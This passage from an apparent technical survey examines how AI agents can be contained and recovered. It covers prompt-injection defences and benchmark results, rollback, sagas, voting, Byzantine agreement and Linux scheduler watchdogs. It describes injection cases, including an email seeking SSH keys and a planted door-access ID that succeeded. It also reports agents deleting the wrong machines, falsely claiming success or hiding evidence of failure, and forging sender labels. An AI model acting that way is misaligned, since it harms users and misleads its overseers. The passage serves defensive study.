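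The labels also have to stay with the email's content when the agent stores it in memory. Otherwise, an attacker could wait for SEAgent to clear its record of paths, which it does after each request. SEAgent therefore restores the link to the inbox when the agent later recalls something from the email.

The same rules can block honest requests. For instance, the rule on sensitive personal data would stop the agent from emailing the tax figure to the mortgage lender. An administrator could change the rule so that SEAgent asks the user first, or add an exception for trusted addresses.

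CaMeL, a design published in 2025, labels individual pieces of data instead of whole tools. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. Another model, which has no access to tools, extracts values such as dates or addresses from the untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each call, a policy uses this record to allow or refuse it.

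The email about SSH keys could not add a step to CaMeL's program, because the model that writes the program never sees the email. It could still supply a false value. Ji and colleagues showed this in a simulated smart home, where the owner asked an agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message, and CaMeL gave the attacker access. A stricter policy could reject every ID from a message, but it would also reject the owner's genuine request.

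### AgentOS's semantic firewall

Liu and colleagues propose a semantic firewall to vet intent in AgentOS, block malicious actions and alert the user. The first part would look for malicious instructions in incoming text. The second would label data from untrusted sources as tainted and prevent it from triggering sensitive operations, such as payments or password changes. The third would check outgoing actions for secrets, such as API keys and financial records.

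The idea of taint labels comes from Aura, an experimental operating system for mobile devices. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, Aura's designers worried that one compromised memory could affect every later operation. Liu and colleagues describe the firewall but did not test it, and much of it would depend on a model's judgement.

| Part of the firewall | What fixed code can enforce | What needs judgement |
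|---|---|---|
| Vetting incoming text | Withholding text that has been flagged | Deciding whether text is malicious |
| Taint labels | Labelling data by source and refusing payments based on tainted data | Separating trusted from untrusted parts of a mixed document |
| Checking outgoing data | Blocking exact copies of known keys | Recognising a secret that the agent has reworded |

A similar proposal, *AgentKernel* (2026), acknowledges these problems. Its semantic firewall is a language model that classifies text, so a stricter setting would block more legitimate text and a more lenient one would let more attacks through. An attacker can also write text that makes trusted and untrusted material hard to tell apart, which can leave dangerous data without a taint label. And if the agent still has its own credentials or direct access to files, it can bypass the firewall.

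The best argument for judging intent is that fixed rules often can't distinguish good actions from bad ones. Emailing a tax return, for example, may or may not be what the user wanted, and a model that has read the user's request can take that into account. A model may also detect a problem that nobody anticipated when writing the rules.

A judge with a low error rate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 99% of malicious actions and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones, and one action in 10,000 is malicious. Out of a million actions, it would catch 99 of the 100 malicious ones and flag 9,999 of the legitimate ones, so about one alarm in 100 would be real. A user whose agent takes 200 actions a day would see about two false alarms a day, and might start approving everything.

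Attackers can also reword an attack and try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of fooling the judge, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Rewording doesn't help against a rule that forbids any email to an unknown address.

Intent is also hardest to judge when the user has left the most to the agent. *AutoDojo* tested attacks on a simulated banking assistant that used Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence. The attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on tasks that left the choice of action open, and 13.9% of the time on tasks that the user had fully specified. A judge can check the agent's proposal against an instruction to pay a named person a fixed sum, but has nothing definite to check it against when the instruction is "Do whatever this email asks".

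A judge of intent is most useful when it can block actions that the fixed rules allow but can't approve actions that they forbid. Its mistakes may then be inconvenient, but they won't give the agent any new authority. Liu and colleagues' proposal is riskier because it gives agents broad access and relies heavily on the firewall to limit it. Sharma and Shah, by contrast, leave the final decision to fixed code.

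### How well the external defences work

Many of the published evaluations use *AgentDojo* (2024), which simulates agents for banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. It plants malicious instructions in the data the agents read, then measures how many attacks succeed and how many legitimate tasks the agents complete. ASB is a similar benchmark with ten scenarios. Of these tests, *INFUSE* (2026) comes closest to testing an agent that controls an operating system, because it applies the defences to agents that work through a shell.

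| Defence | Measured by | Test | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | *Progent* | AgentDojo | 39.9%, 1.0% | About the same as without it |
| Progent | *Progent* | ASB | 70.3%, 3.9% | About the same as without it |
| Progent | *INFUSE* | Shell-based agents | No measurable reduction | 64–75% fewer on three of four models |
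| CaMeL | *The Devil is in the Context* | Newly generated attacks | 17.5%, 2.5% | 27.5% |
| CaMeL-style control | *INFUSE* | Shell-based agents | No measurable reduction | A smaller loss than with Progent |
| SEAgent | Ji and colleagues | AgentDojo | 39.1%, 0% | Measured on other benchmarks |

Progent's developers tested it with GPT-4o, an old model that was easy to attack, and automatically approved every request for broader permissions. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. *Bounded Agents* (2026), by a different team, reran Progent with hand-written rules and also found no successful attacks. In that test, agents under attack completed about 60% of the banking tasks and 89% of the office tasks.

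These results make the failure in *INFUSE* more important. *INFUSE* used its own adaptations of Progent and CaMeL, so better versions might succeed where these did not. But shells are probably harder to control in this way than the tools in AgentDojo. A tool that sends email has a separate field for the recipient, which a rule can check, whereas a shell command can do almost anything, and many different commands can have the same effect. For agents that use a shell, a kernel-enforced sandbox seems a safer foundation than rules about the text of commands.

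CaMeL's effect on useful work is less certain. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that it stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while agents completed a comparable share of tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the 27.5% in the later test. The way developers describe tools may partly explain the difference. CaMeL writes its program before any tool returns output, so it needs information about the output's form in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that agents needed this information added to their tool descriptions before CaMeL was reasonably useful.

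CaMeL was also significantly slower than filters and defences based on prompts in the tests reported in *ToolFence* (2026). The paper attributes this to writing and running a program for each task, rewriting it after errors and calling another model to read untrusted text.

SEAgent's rules add less than a hundredth of a second on average, but its memory component raised the average time for a one-tool task from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds on API-Bank, a benchmark of everyday tool use. Average accuracy in this test fell from 73% to 68%, which Ji and colleagues call modest, but accuracy on tasks that needed two tools fell from 74% to 50%.

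A system that refused every action would also stop every attack, so SEAgent's 0% on AgentDojo means little unless its agents could still do their work there. In a version of API-Bank without the memory component, SEAgent wrongly blocked no tasks with one or two tools and 5% of those with three or more. Those tasks may be easier for SEAgent than AgentDojo's, many of which require an agent to read outside content and act on it.

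Some defences may protect against attacks that newer models already resist. *aiAuthZ* tested a strict list of approved payees on two models that had withstood every attack without it. The list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. It also blocked some payments that the models tried to make to attackers, but none of these would have counted as a successful attack.

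### What fixed rules leave open

Someone has to write and update the rules. Ji and colleagues had a language model label the tools and a person correct the labels. Even so, SEAgent twice blocked legitimate tasks because the labels marked Wikipedia as untrustworthy, once when an agent tried to record health data after looking something up. Trusting Wikipedia would fix this, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so attackers could exploit that trust.

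Systems also differ in how they handle actions that no rule covers. Progent refuses them, so a missing rule stops legitimate work and somebody will probably notice, whereas SEAgent allows them, so a missing rule may go unnoticed until an attacker finds the gap. Users can also weaken SEAgent's rules by choosing its option to always allow a particular pattern.

Progent's rules don't work for agents that click on a screen, because a click specifies only a position, and something else has to identify the button there. The agent workspace in Windows relies on clicking and typing, so a rule about email recipients would need information from the email program as well as from the agent.

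The benchmarks also leave out accidents. They test whether planted text can make an agent do what an attacker wants, and Ji and colleagues explicitly assume that agents exceed their authority only when an attacker prompts them. No attacker prompted the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Progent's developers exclude attacks that stay within a task's permissions, such as persuading a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from several acceptable ones. Progent wouldn't block an agent's mistake within those permissions either.

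Fixed rules can prevent more of these mistakes when the request is precise. A rule limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to the three virtual machines it was allowed to delete would have protected the three it chose instead. "Clean up my workspace" names no files, so a rule based on it would have to allow the agent to delete anything in the folder, including the only copy of a contract.

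## Can the system undo what an agent has done?

When a rule allows an agent to delete any file in a folder, the next defence is a way to recover them. Rollback returns a system to a recorded earlier state, and Liu and colleagues consider it the most critical part of fault tolerance in AgentOS. They want the file system to take frequent snapshots. If the user or an automatic check found a mistake, the Agent Kernel would step back through the agent's actions and restore "absolute system integrity in milliseconds".

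Modern file systems can restore files that quickly. But recovery starts only after somebody notices the mistake, and no snapshot can recall an email.

### Snapshots, logs, transactions and compensation

Liu and colleagues name two file systems, ZFS and Btrfs, that normally avoid overwriting data. Both store a file's contents in blocks on the disk and use a tree of pointers to record which blocks belong to which file. When a program changes a file, the file system writes the new contents to free blocks and then writes new pointers up to the top of the tree, a method called copy-on-write. A snapshot keeps the old top of the tree and every block it leads to, so taking one doesn't involve copying any files.

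The file system can't reuse the blocks that hold the old data while the snapshot exists. If an agent deletes 50 gigabytes of files to free up space, those 50 gigabytes stay occupied until the snapshot expires. The snapshot is also on the same disk as the original files, so it won't help if the disk fails.

A file system can use a log to protect against interruptions. Moving a file changes two folders, and a power cut between the changes could leave the file in both folders or in neither. The file system can prevent this by first writing both changes to the log and marking the entry complete. After a restart, it carries out complete entries and ignores incomplete ones. This keeps the folders consistent but doesn't correct mistakes. If an agent deletes the wrong file just before a power cut, the file system may use the log to finish the deletion after the restart. To reverse a change, the system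 needs an undo log, which also records the old value, such as the file's previous location.

A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. For example, an agent could make twenty edits in a private copy of a folder, and the system could then apply them all to the original at once or discard the copy. Li and colleagues list transactions among the protections that today's coding agents mostly lack.

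Transactions of this kind are impractical when the steps involve separate companies, such as an airline and a hotel. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, use an older method called a saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced in 1987. A saga pairs each step Tᵢ with a compensating action Cᵢ that reverses its effect as far as possible. If step j fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the earlier steps in reverse order:

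Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

In Chang and Geng's example, an agent books a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne and a Cologne hotel, in that order. If the last booking fails, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. The airline may charge a cancellation fee, so the traveller could end up with no trip and less money.

Steinder and Franke propose that the platform sort tool calls into reversible, compensable and irreversible, and require extra authorisation for the irreversible ones. They doubt that sagas suit agents, because a saga's designers need to know the steps and possible failures in advance. One answer is to give each tool its own undo action, so that the system can reverse whatever sequence the agent chose. This works for a tool that only books hotel rooms, but less well for a shell, where a snapshot is more useful because no single undo action fits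 every command.

### "Clean up my workspace" in four steps

Suppose a user types "clean up my workspace", and the system takes a snapshot of her disk before the agent starts. The agent archives some local files, deletes a cache, empties a shared cloud folder and emails her colleagues that the old files are gone.

| Step | What the snapshot restores | What needs compensation | What stays done |
|---|---|---|---|
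| Move local files | The files' original locations | Links that other programs have made to the new locations | Any job that failed while the files were missing |
| Delete a cache | The cache, if the snapshot covers it | Otherwise, programs have to rebuild it | Time lost while programs ran slowly |
| Empty a shared cloud folder | At most, a copy on the user's own disk | The provider's copy, from its bin or version history | Colleagues' lost time, and any files the provider no longer has |
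| Send an email | Nothing that the recipients have | A second email that corrects the first | Whatever the recipients learned or did |

It often makes sense to leave caches out of snapshots, because programs can compute or download the data again. But if an agent deletes a folder of original data that it mistook for a cache, and the snapshot left that folder out, the snapshot can't restore it. Users may not know what their snapshots cover. For instance, a Btrfs snapshot of a subvolume leaves out any other subvolumes nested inside it.

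Even when the user has a local copy of the cloud folder, a rollback may not restore the files permanently. The program that synchronises the folder might upload the restored files again, or it might delete them to match the empty folder online.

Rollback can also make the email problem worse. If the snapshot covers the mail program's sent folder, restoring it removes the user's record of the email, while her colleagues still have the email. An agent that checks the folder might then send the email again.

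Leaving the irreversible steps until last helps. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which agents made fewer irreversible mistakes when their external actions were held in a buffer until they passed a check. In this example, the email and the cloud deletion would wait until someone had checked the local changes. But an agent can't continue if its next step depends on a reply from outside.

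### Milliseconds to restore, hours to notice

The best support for the speed claim comes from *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026), which describes a system that gives coding agents copy-on-write workspaces. The system restored 200 damaged files, totaling 12.8 megabytes, in an average of 8.68 milliseconds. A Btrfs snapshot took 2.1 milliseconds for 10,000 files already saved to disk, but 27.9 milliseconds for 1,000 newly written files, because the system first had to finish writing them to disk.

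Total recovery time is the time it takes to notice the mistake, restore the snapshot, and repair whatever the snapshot didn't cover. If the user discovers at noon that a contract is missing, noticing has taken three hours, more than a million times as long as the restoration in Zhao's test, so restoring the snapshot faster would make no practical difference.

Automatic detection could shorten the delay. Liu and colleagues suggest "meta-reflection algorithms" to look for mistakes in the agent's actions. But Steinder and Franke warn that agents can falsely claim success or delete evidence of failure. Some errors also show up late. In one of their examples, an out-of-date memory record at step 3 causes a visible failure at step 18. Deleting a contract might cause no visible failure until somebody needs it. If the system keeps snapshots for a day and the user looks for the contract a month later,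 rollback can't restore it.

The longer the delay, the more good work a rollback can destroy. If the user spent the morning writing a report, restoring the whole disk to its 9:00 state would bring back the contract but delete three hours of writing. She could avoid this by copying only the contract out of the snapshot. Recovery is harder when the agent and the user have both changed the same file. *ACRFence* (2026), which collects reports of such problems from 12 agent frameworks, lists four reports for the code editor Cursor under the description "Undo reverts unrelated agents".

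Restoring the disk also leaves running programs as they were. A program that has already loaded a bad setting will keep using it, and may save it over the restored file. Some tools record the state of running programs as well as files. *AgentRewind* (2026) mentions DeltaBox, which can roll back both in an agent's sandbox. But *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that even a checkpoint of every part of an agent system generally doesn't restore outside mailboxes, payment systems or remote services.

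The claim of "absolute system integrity in milliseconds" is therefore reasonable about speed, at least for modest numbers of local files, but wrong about completeness.

### When a restored agent resumes

An agent restored to a checkpoint may have no record of what it did after that checkpoint was saved. *ACRFence* describes an agent that makes a bank transfer and is then restored to an earlier checkpoint by its framework. The agent repeats the transfer, but its model generates a new reference number, so the bank accepts a second payment. A conventional program would normally retry with the same number, so the bank could reject the duplicate. Conventional code could prevent the agent's double payment by choosing the number once and storing it where a rollback can't erase it.

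*ACRFence* reports that a maintainer of LangGraph, a framework for building agents, confirmed that agents can repeat actions in this way and said the problem was difficult to fix. Google warns developers in its agent framework's documentation that rewinding cannot undo outside effects.

An action can also happen twice without a rollback. In an example from *UndoBench* (2026), a payment service charges a customer but its reply gets lost, so the agent sees only a timeout. The agent may charge the customer twice if it tries again, or leave them having paid for nothing if it gives up. A saga has the same problem, because which steps it should reverse depends on whether the failed step took effect. The safest response is to check with the payment service whether the charge went through. *UndoBench* tests whether agents that can complete a task normally can also recover from faults like this, using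 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios from eight areas of business.

The agent's records have to match the restored machine. *Planarian* (2026) argues that a recovery system must keep local files, remote services and the agent's context (the text its model can see) consistent. If the system restores the files but not the context, the context may still include, for example, a message that a folder is clean when it no longer is. If it restores only the context, the agent may make plans that rely on files that no longer exist.

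Deleting text from the conversation may not remove its influence either. Servers that run language models save time by storing intermediate calculations from text they have already processed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an audit in which calculations left over from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the abandoned text.

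But an agent with no record of a failed attempt may make the same mistake again. *AgentRewind* therefore keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts when it restores the agent and its environment together.

### Which failures have working systems recovered from?

*GoEX* (2024), an early proposal for undoing agents' actions, argued that users should be able to check the effects of a model's action after it runs and reverse them if necessary, instead of judging every action beforehand. It paired undo with "damage confinement", which limits how much harm an action can do. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and mechanisms that reverse effects outside the system, such as payments, were rarer still.

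**Aegis OS** runs on top of macOS or Linux and gives each coding agent a private copy of the project. The developer's own files change only when the agent commits its work, which normally requires the developer's approval. Before writing anything, the system compares the agent's version of each changed file with the original and with the developer's current version. It combines edits to different lines, but if two agents have changed the same line in incompatible ways, it rejects the whole batch of changes.

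This would work for the first two steps of the workspace example. The agent would delete the contract only from its private copy, and the user could spot the deletion in the list of changes. But users can grant a lease that lets most changes through for an hour without further approval. A mistaken deletion could then reach the real folder, where the rollback command couldn't undo it, because it restores only the private copy.

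Zhao tested rollback by inserting syntax errors into 10, 50 and 200 program files, with five trials at each size. Every restored project passed the compiler's checks. Copying the 200 files back one at a time took 20.63 milliseconds, about 12 milliseconds longer than the faster method.

Other tests are more relevant to agents' mistakes. Ten commands to delete or truncate project files damaged the originals in a setup modelled on current coding agents' sandboxes, but none did under Aegis OS. When three agents edited the same file, Aegis OS kept all three sets of changes, while writing directly to a shared file kept only one. Aegis OS also caught all ten conflicts in which agents edited the same line. In another ten trials, one agent renamed a function while another added code that used the old name. The edits were on different lines, so they merged cleanly but broke the program. A compiler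 check caught all ten errors before the commit.

Zhao chose all these failures in advance. The tests did not include an outside action that needed reversing, or a mistake noticed only after a commit. The protection also depends on the agent's file changes and commands going through Aegis OS, so users have to disable or intercept the agent's built-in tools.

**STRATUS** repairs faults in cloud services. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, divide the work among agents that detect a fault, diagnose it, try a repair and undo the repair if it fails. Each repair is a transaction of at most 20 commands. The system measures the severity of the fault before and after:

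μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

Here A is the number of alerts, V is the number of broken service guarantees, L is the number of unhealthy servers, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. The system keeps a repair only if the severity, μ, is no higher afterwards than before. In one example, a software upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so the system keeps the upgrade. In another, a faulty version raises severity from 15 to 30, so the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent.

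Chen and colleagues prove that, between transactions, severity never exceeds its starting level. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly, which they concede is difficult when a repair affects application data or outside systems. It also does not cover new faults with other causes. Severity can still rise temporarily during a transaction, and although this is hidden from the other agents, customers could notice it.

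STRATUS makes undo possible by rejecting actions it cannot reverse or replacing them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. This would be the most useful feature for cleaning up a workspace, because deleting a contract by mistake raises no alerts and breaks no servers. The severity score μ would therefore stay the same, and the system would keep the change.

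STRATUS lets only one of its agents change the system at a time, which avoids conflicts between them but prevents repairs from running in parallel. On AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks in which agents repair faults in cloud applications, its success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents in tests with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. This shows that being able to undo and retry can help an agent finish a repair, but the success rate doesn't measure how accurately undo restores the system.

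The evidence for **SagaLLM** is weaker. Chang and Geng tested it in March 2025 on four planning problems, two about a Thanksgiving dinner and two about a wedding. The tests included two disruptions, a flight arriving three hours late and an accident that tripled travel times to and from the airport. They compared SagaLLM with four language models working alone, but described the results in words such as "full" and "always" instead of reporting success rates. They write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also call the plan from GPT-o1, one of the four models, feasible. The experiments changed schedules and didn't cancel real bookings, so they don't show whether compensation works when a hotel refuses a refund.

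After the accident, DeepSeek R1, one of the models that failed, produced a new plan in which a driver left for the airport at 1:00, even though he had already arrived there by 12:40 in the original plan. An agent that makes this kind of mistake while reversing its own actions could cancel the wrong booking or miss one that needed cancelling. SagaLLM therefore keeps its record of completed actions outside the model, in a log that the agents cannot rewrite.

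## How can the system keep running, or stop, when the agent is wrong?

A snapshot or an undo log helps only after an agent has made a mistake. Fault tolerance also means continuing to work, or failing safely, while a component is still wrong. Engineers mostly achieve this by comparing the outputs of several components or keeping a simpler component ready to take over. If neither works, somebody has to stop the agent, which is difficult when other services depend on it.

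### Voting among several agents

Suppose three agents each decide whether to delete a file, and fixed code deletes it only if at least two of them choose deletion. If each agent is wrong with probability e and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

The term 3e²(1 − e) is the probability that exactly two agents are wrong, and e³ is the probability that all three are. If each agent has an error rate of 5%, the two terms add up to an error rate of 0.73% for the group.

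Now suppose that a fifth of each agent's errors are common to all three. All the agents are then wrong together on 1% of decisions, and voting can't correct those errors, even with more agents. On the other 99%, each agent makes an independent error about 4% of the time, so two or more of them are wrong in roughly 0.5% of cases. The total is about 1.5%, twice the rate for independent errors.

| Number of agents | Error rate, independent errors | Error rate, a fifth of errors shared |
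|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% |

If each agent is wrong more than half the time, which could happen with a misleading request, voting makes the result worse.

Software engineers once hoped that programmers who worked separately would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, without working together, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

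Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as if their errors had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Some students had made the same logical mistake, and others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

The experiment shows that multiplying the error rates of separate programs can badly overstate the benefit of voting, not that voting is useless. Three agents that run the same model have more in common than those students did, and even different models share errors, so the agents' errors may overlap by more than a fifth.

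Voting also requires answers that code can compare. Three agents asked to clean up a workspace might return three different plans, one of which moves a folder that another deletes. The agents must also propose actions without carrying them out, and running three of them costs about three times as much as running one. Voting therefore suits occasional yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to delete a particular database, better than it suits every step of a long task.

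### Agreement when one participant misleads the others

The vote above relies on trusted code to count it. Agents on separate machines may instead have to agree by exchanging messages, and a faulty agent can send "delete" to one agent and "keep" to another. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed that a group needs at least 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f that behave arbitrarily, so tolerating one faulty agent takes at least four agents in total.

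Three agents aren't enough because the honest ones can't always work out which one is faulty. Suppose agent A sends its decision to B and C, which then compare what they received. B has "delete" from A, but C reports that A sent "keep". Either A sent conflicting messages or C is misreporting, and B would have the same evidence in both cases. A fourth agent, D, gives B a third version of A's message. If A is honest, at most one of the three versions is wrong, so the majority is right. If A is faulty, B, C and D are all honest, so they share the same three versions and reach the same result.

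The 3f + 1 requirement assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that a missing message is detectable and that each receiver knows who sent a message. Agents don't always meet the last condition. Li and colleagues found that a sub-agent in Codex CLI could put a false sender label in its report, and the parent agent couldn't tell it from a real one. Claude Code and Gemini CLI both format reports so that a forged label can't pass as genuine. Unforgeable signatures reduce the number of participants needed, at least when messages arrive on time. With a trusted vote counter, 2f + 1 participants are enough, which is why three agents could tolerate one fault in the earlier example.

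Such a protocol doesn't help if more than f participants are faulty, and a defect in a model they share could affect all of them. The protocol also guarantees only that the honest participants reach the same decision, so four agents that all mistake a contract for a leftover draft will agree to delete it.

### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex design backs up a complex controller with a simple one, rather than with more complex components. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it for control systems in the 1990s, and Sha explained the reasoning in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The complex controller normally runs the machine because it performs better, while the simple one, which engineers can verify, stands by. A monitor switches control between them.

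The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller can't recover. On a motorised cart that balances an upright pole, for example, the simple controller can rescue a pole that leans slightly, but beyond a certain angle and speed nothing can stop it from falling. The complex controller therefore stays in charge only while the simple controller can always recover from every state that the complex controller's next action could produce. Otherwise the monitor switches to the simple controller before the complex one can act.

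Engineers therefore have to verify the simple controller, the monitor and their calculation of S, but they don't have to prove that the complex controller is correct, or even find out what is wrong with it. Sha's example from aviation is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control rules from the older 747.

### How Linux removes a faulty scheduler

Linux has a similar arrangement for its scheduler. Since version 6.12, the sched_ext framework has let administrators replace the scheduler while the machine is running. The replacement is a BPF program, a restricted program that the kernel checks before loading. According to the kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class*, the default scheduler returns if the kernel detects an error, if a task that is ready to run stalls, or if someone presses a special key combination. The kernel also ignores some invalid choices by the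 replacement, such as assigning a task to a processor it isn't allowed to use.

Vernet (2023), in *[PATCH 15/36] sched_ext*, explains that a scheduler's most common serious fault is leaving a task waiting too long. His patch added a watchdog to catch this. Each task records when it became ready to run. The watchdog regularly scans the waiting tasks and removes the scheduler if any of them has waited longer than the limit, which is 30 seconds unless the scheduler sets a shorter one. The scans are half the limit apart, so with a 30-second limit, a task could wait about 45 seconds before the watchdog reacts. A bad scheduler might also keep the watchdog from running, so the kernel's timer checks that the watchdog is still working.

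Unlike Simplex, sched_ext reacts after the system has left the safe range. That is usually acceptable because a delayed task loses only time, and the default scheduler can take over the waiting tasks.

According to the documentation, the system keeps its integrity "no matter what the BPF scheduler does", but the developers have had to repair the mechanism several times. While the kernel removes a scheduler, it runs tasks in a temporary fallback mode. Heo (2025), in *[PATCHSET v2 sched_ext/for-6.19] sched_ext*, describes how this mode originally put every task in one queue, which could leave the processors of a large machine busy without making progress. A bad scheduler could also lock up the system by filling a shared queue with tasks that many of the processors weren't allowed to run, so that each processor wasted its time searching the queue. Heo (2025), in *[GIT PULL] sched_ext*, summarises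 the changes for Linux 6.19, which gave each processor its own queue in the fallback mode.

A fault described in July 2026 could disable the watchdog. A scheduler could keep assigning a task to a processor it was not allowed to use, and the kernel would reject each assignment and put the task back in the queue. This repeated work had priority over the timer, so it blocked both detection and recovery on that processor until a last-resort lockup detector intervened. The developers had assumed the repetition was safe because the watchdog would find a task that never ran. The fix in Heo (2026), in *[PATCH v3 sched_ext/for-7.3] sched_ext* removes the responsible scheduler after a task has gone back into the queue more than 256 times without running.

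The fix also limits how much the kernel shuts down. According to the *History log of /linux/kernel/sched/ext/sub.c*, Linux 7.3 lets one scheduler hand a group of tasks to another and lend it some processors. An existing limit on repeated queueing removed the whole hierarchy of schedulers even when only a subordinate one was at fault. The new limit removes only the scheduler that caused the problem.

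These repairs concern a small supervisor with one narrow job. A supervisor for an agent layer like AgentOS's would have much more to check, and it too would need processor time and a timer that the agent could not block.

### Schedulers written by agents

Linux can usually remove a bad scheduler, so researchers have started letting agents write schedulers. In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) first gave Claude Code full permissions and asked it to write a basic scheduler from an empty folder. One of three attempts succeeded. It took 33 minutes and cost $6, while an expert would typically need five minutes. The other two produced only pseudo-code and a tool for observing schedulers. The working scheduler was slower than the Linux default on some workloads, and the agent could have crashed the machine during testing.

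The researchers then built SchedCP, which gives an agent tools for measuring a workload and choosing, changing or writing a scheduler. The agent doesn't need administrator rights. The kernel's checker examines memory safety and confirms that the code will finish. SchedCP also analyzes the code for starvation and unfairness, then tests its correctness and speed in a small virtual machine. A scheduler that passes starts with a limited, monitored deployment, and SchedCP reverts to the previous one if performance gets worse.

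With SchedCP, an agent running Claude Opus 4 made the Linux kernel compile 1.79 times as fast as under the default scheduler. The agent's first choice performed poorly on schbench, a scheduling test, but after three rounds of changes, throughput was 1.60 times the default and the delay exceeded by only the slowest 1% of cases was 2.11 times better. For eight batch workloads, the agent wrote a scheduler that started the longest job first, which cut average delay by 20%. Writing a scheduler took 2.5 minutes and cost $0.45.

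The gains on kernel compilation and schbench came from choosing and configuring schedulers that people had already written. The evaluation is also preliminary, with two machines and three runs per test. Zheng and colleagues measured speed and cost, so their results don't show how many dangerous schedulers the checks would stop.

In a larger test in November 2026, *MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.5 write schedulers for 120 combinations of machine, main program and background work. All 120 improved the main program's performance over the Linux default, by 26.5% on average. For three kinds of server, the test measured performance by the delay that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, and in a few cases the average delay got worse. The system tailored each scheduler to one workload, so the results don't show what happens when the workload changes.

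An agent that only has to speed up one program can do it by starving the others. Zhang and colleagues therefore accept a scheduler for a server only if

L ≤ αL₀ and B ≥ ρB₀

Here L is the main program's delay and B is the amount of background work completed. L₀ and B₀ are the same measurements under the default scheduler, α sets the required improvement, and ρ is the share of background work that the new scheduler must preserve, such as 85%. In a selection of cases, the model made 69 attempts, of which 12 failed to compile or pass the kernel's checks, 33 missed the performance conditions and 24 passed.

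In both systems, before the scheduler runs, a language model writes or selects fixed code that chooses tasks, because the model would be far too slow to choose each one itself. The code can still be wrong, but developers can test it beforehand.

### Where designers can state a safe range

Scheduling suits this approach because code can measure the harm. It can check whether a task has run within 30 seconds without knowing why the scheduler made its choice. Memory also has measurable limits, but mistakes can do more harm. A program with too little memory slows down, and giving it more usually fixes the problem. If the whole machine runs out, Linux kills a program to free some memory, and any unsaved work in it is lost. The fallback therefore has to take over early, as in Simplex, while some memory is still free.

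For files and accounts, code can check some limits, but they miss many of the worst mistakes.

| Resource | Limit that code can check | Possible fallback | Mistake within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor time | No ready task waits more than 30 seconds | The default scheduler | Every task runs, but slowly |
| Memory | Free memory stays above a reserve | Fixed shares for each program | One program gets less than it could use |
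| Files | At most ten deletions a minute | A halt to all deletions | The agent deletes the only copy of a contract |
| Accounts | At least one administrator can log in | A freeze on account changes | The wrong person gets administrator rights |

A monitor would have to know what the contract meant to its owner to recognise that deleting it was a mistake. The fallbacks are also weaker than they are for a scheduler. The default scheduler does the same job as the one it replaces, perhaps less efficiently, but no simple, verified program can clean up a workspace in an agent's place. The fallback is therefore to stop the work and leave it for a person.

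### Limiting the damage while the agent runs

Watchdogs are harder to build for agents than for schedulers. Steinder and Franke point out that the health checks on cloud platforms return only a yes or no and are designed for deterministic programs. An agent that is deleting the wrong folder would pass such a check. It may also report progress it hasn't made, so a useful watchdog would have to measure changes on the machine itself.

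A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time. Even with a limit of ten deletions a minute, an agent could delete 1,800 files if the user took three hours to react. Slowing the agent helps only if something also detects the mistake. Sharma and Shah propose that the system slow, suspend or quarantine an agent after warning signs, such as policy checks repeatedly blocking its requests.

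A circuit breaker in software counts failed calls to a service and, after a set number, blocks further calls for a while. It then lets a test call through and resumes normal service only if that call succeeds. This would interrupt retries that turn one request into 27. But a plausible wrong answer won't trigger it, and it works only if it covers every route to the service.

In a staged release, a new model, policy or extension goes to a small part of the fleet first. Suppose a new version damages one machine in 10,000 each day. If the owner of a million machines tries it on 1% of them, there is a 63% chance of at least one damaged machine on the first day and a 99.9% chance within a week. A week's trial would damage about seven machines, while updating the whole fleet at once would damage about 700 in the same time. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers so quickly that even a short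 trial on a few customers' machines would probably have revealed the problem.

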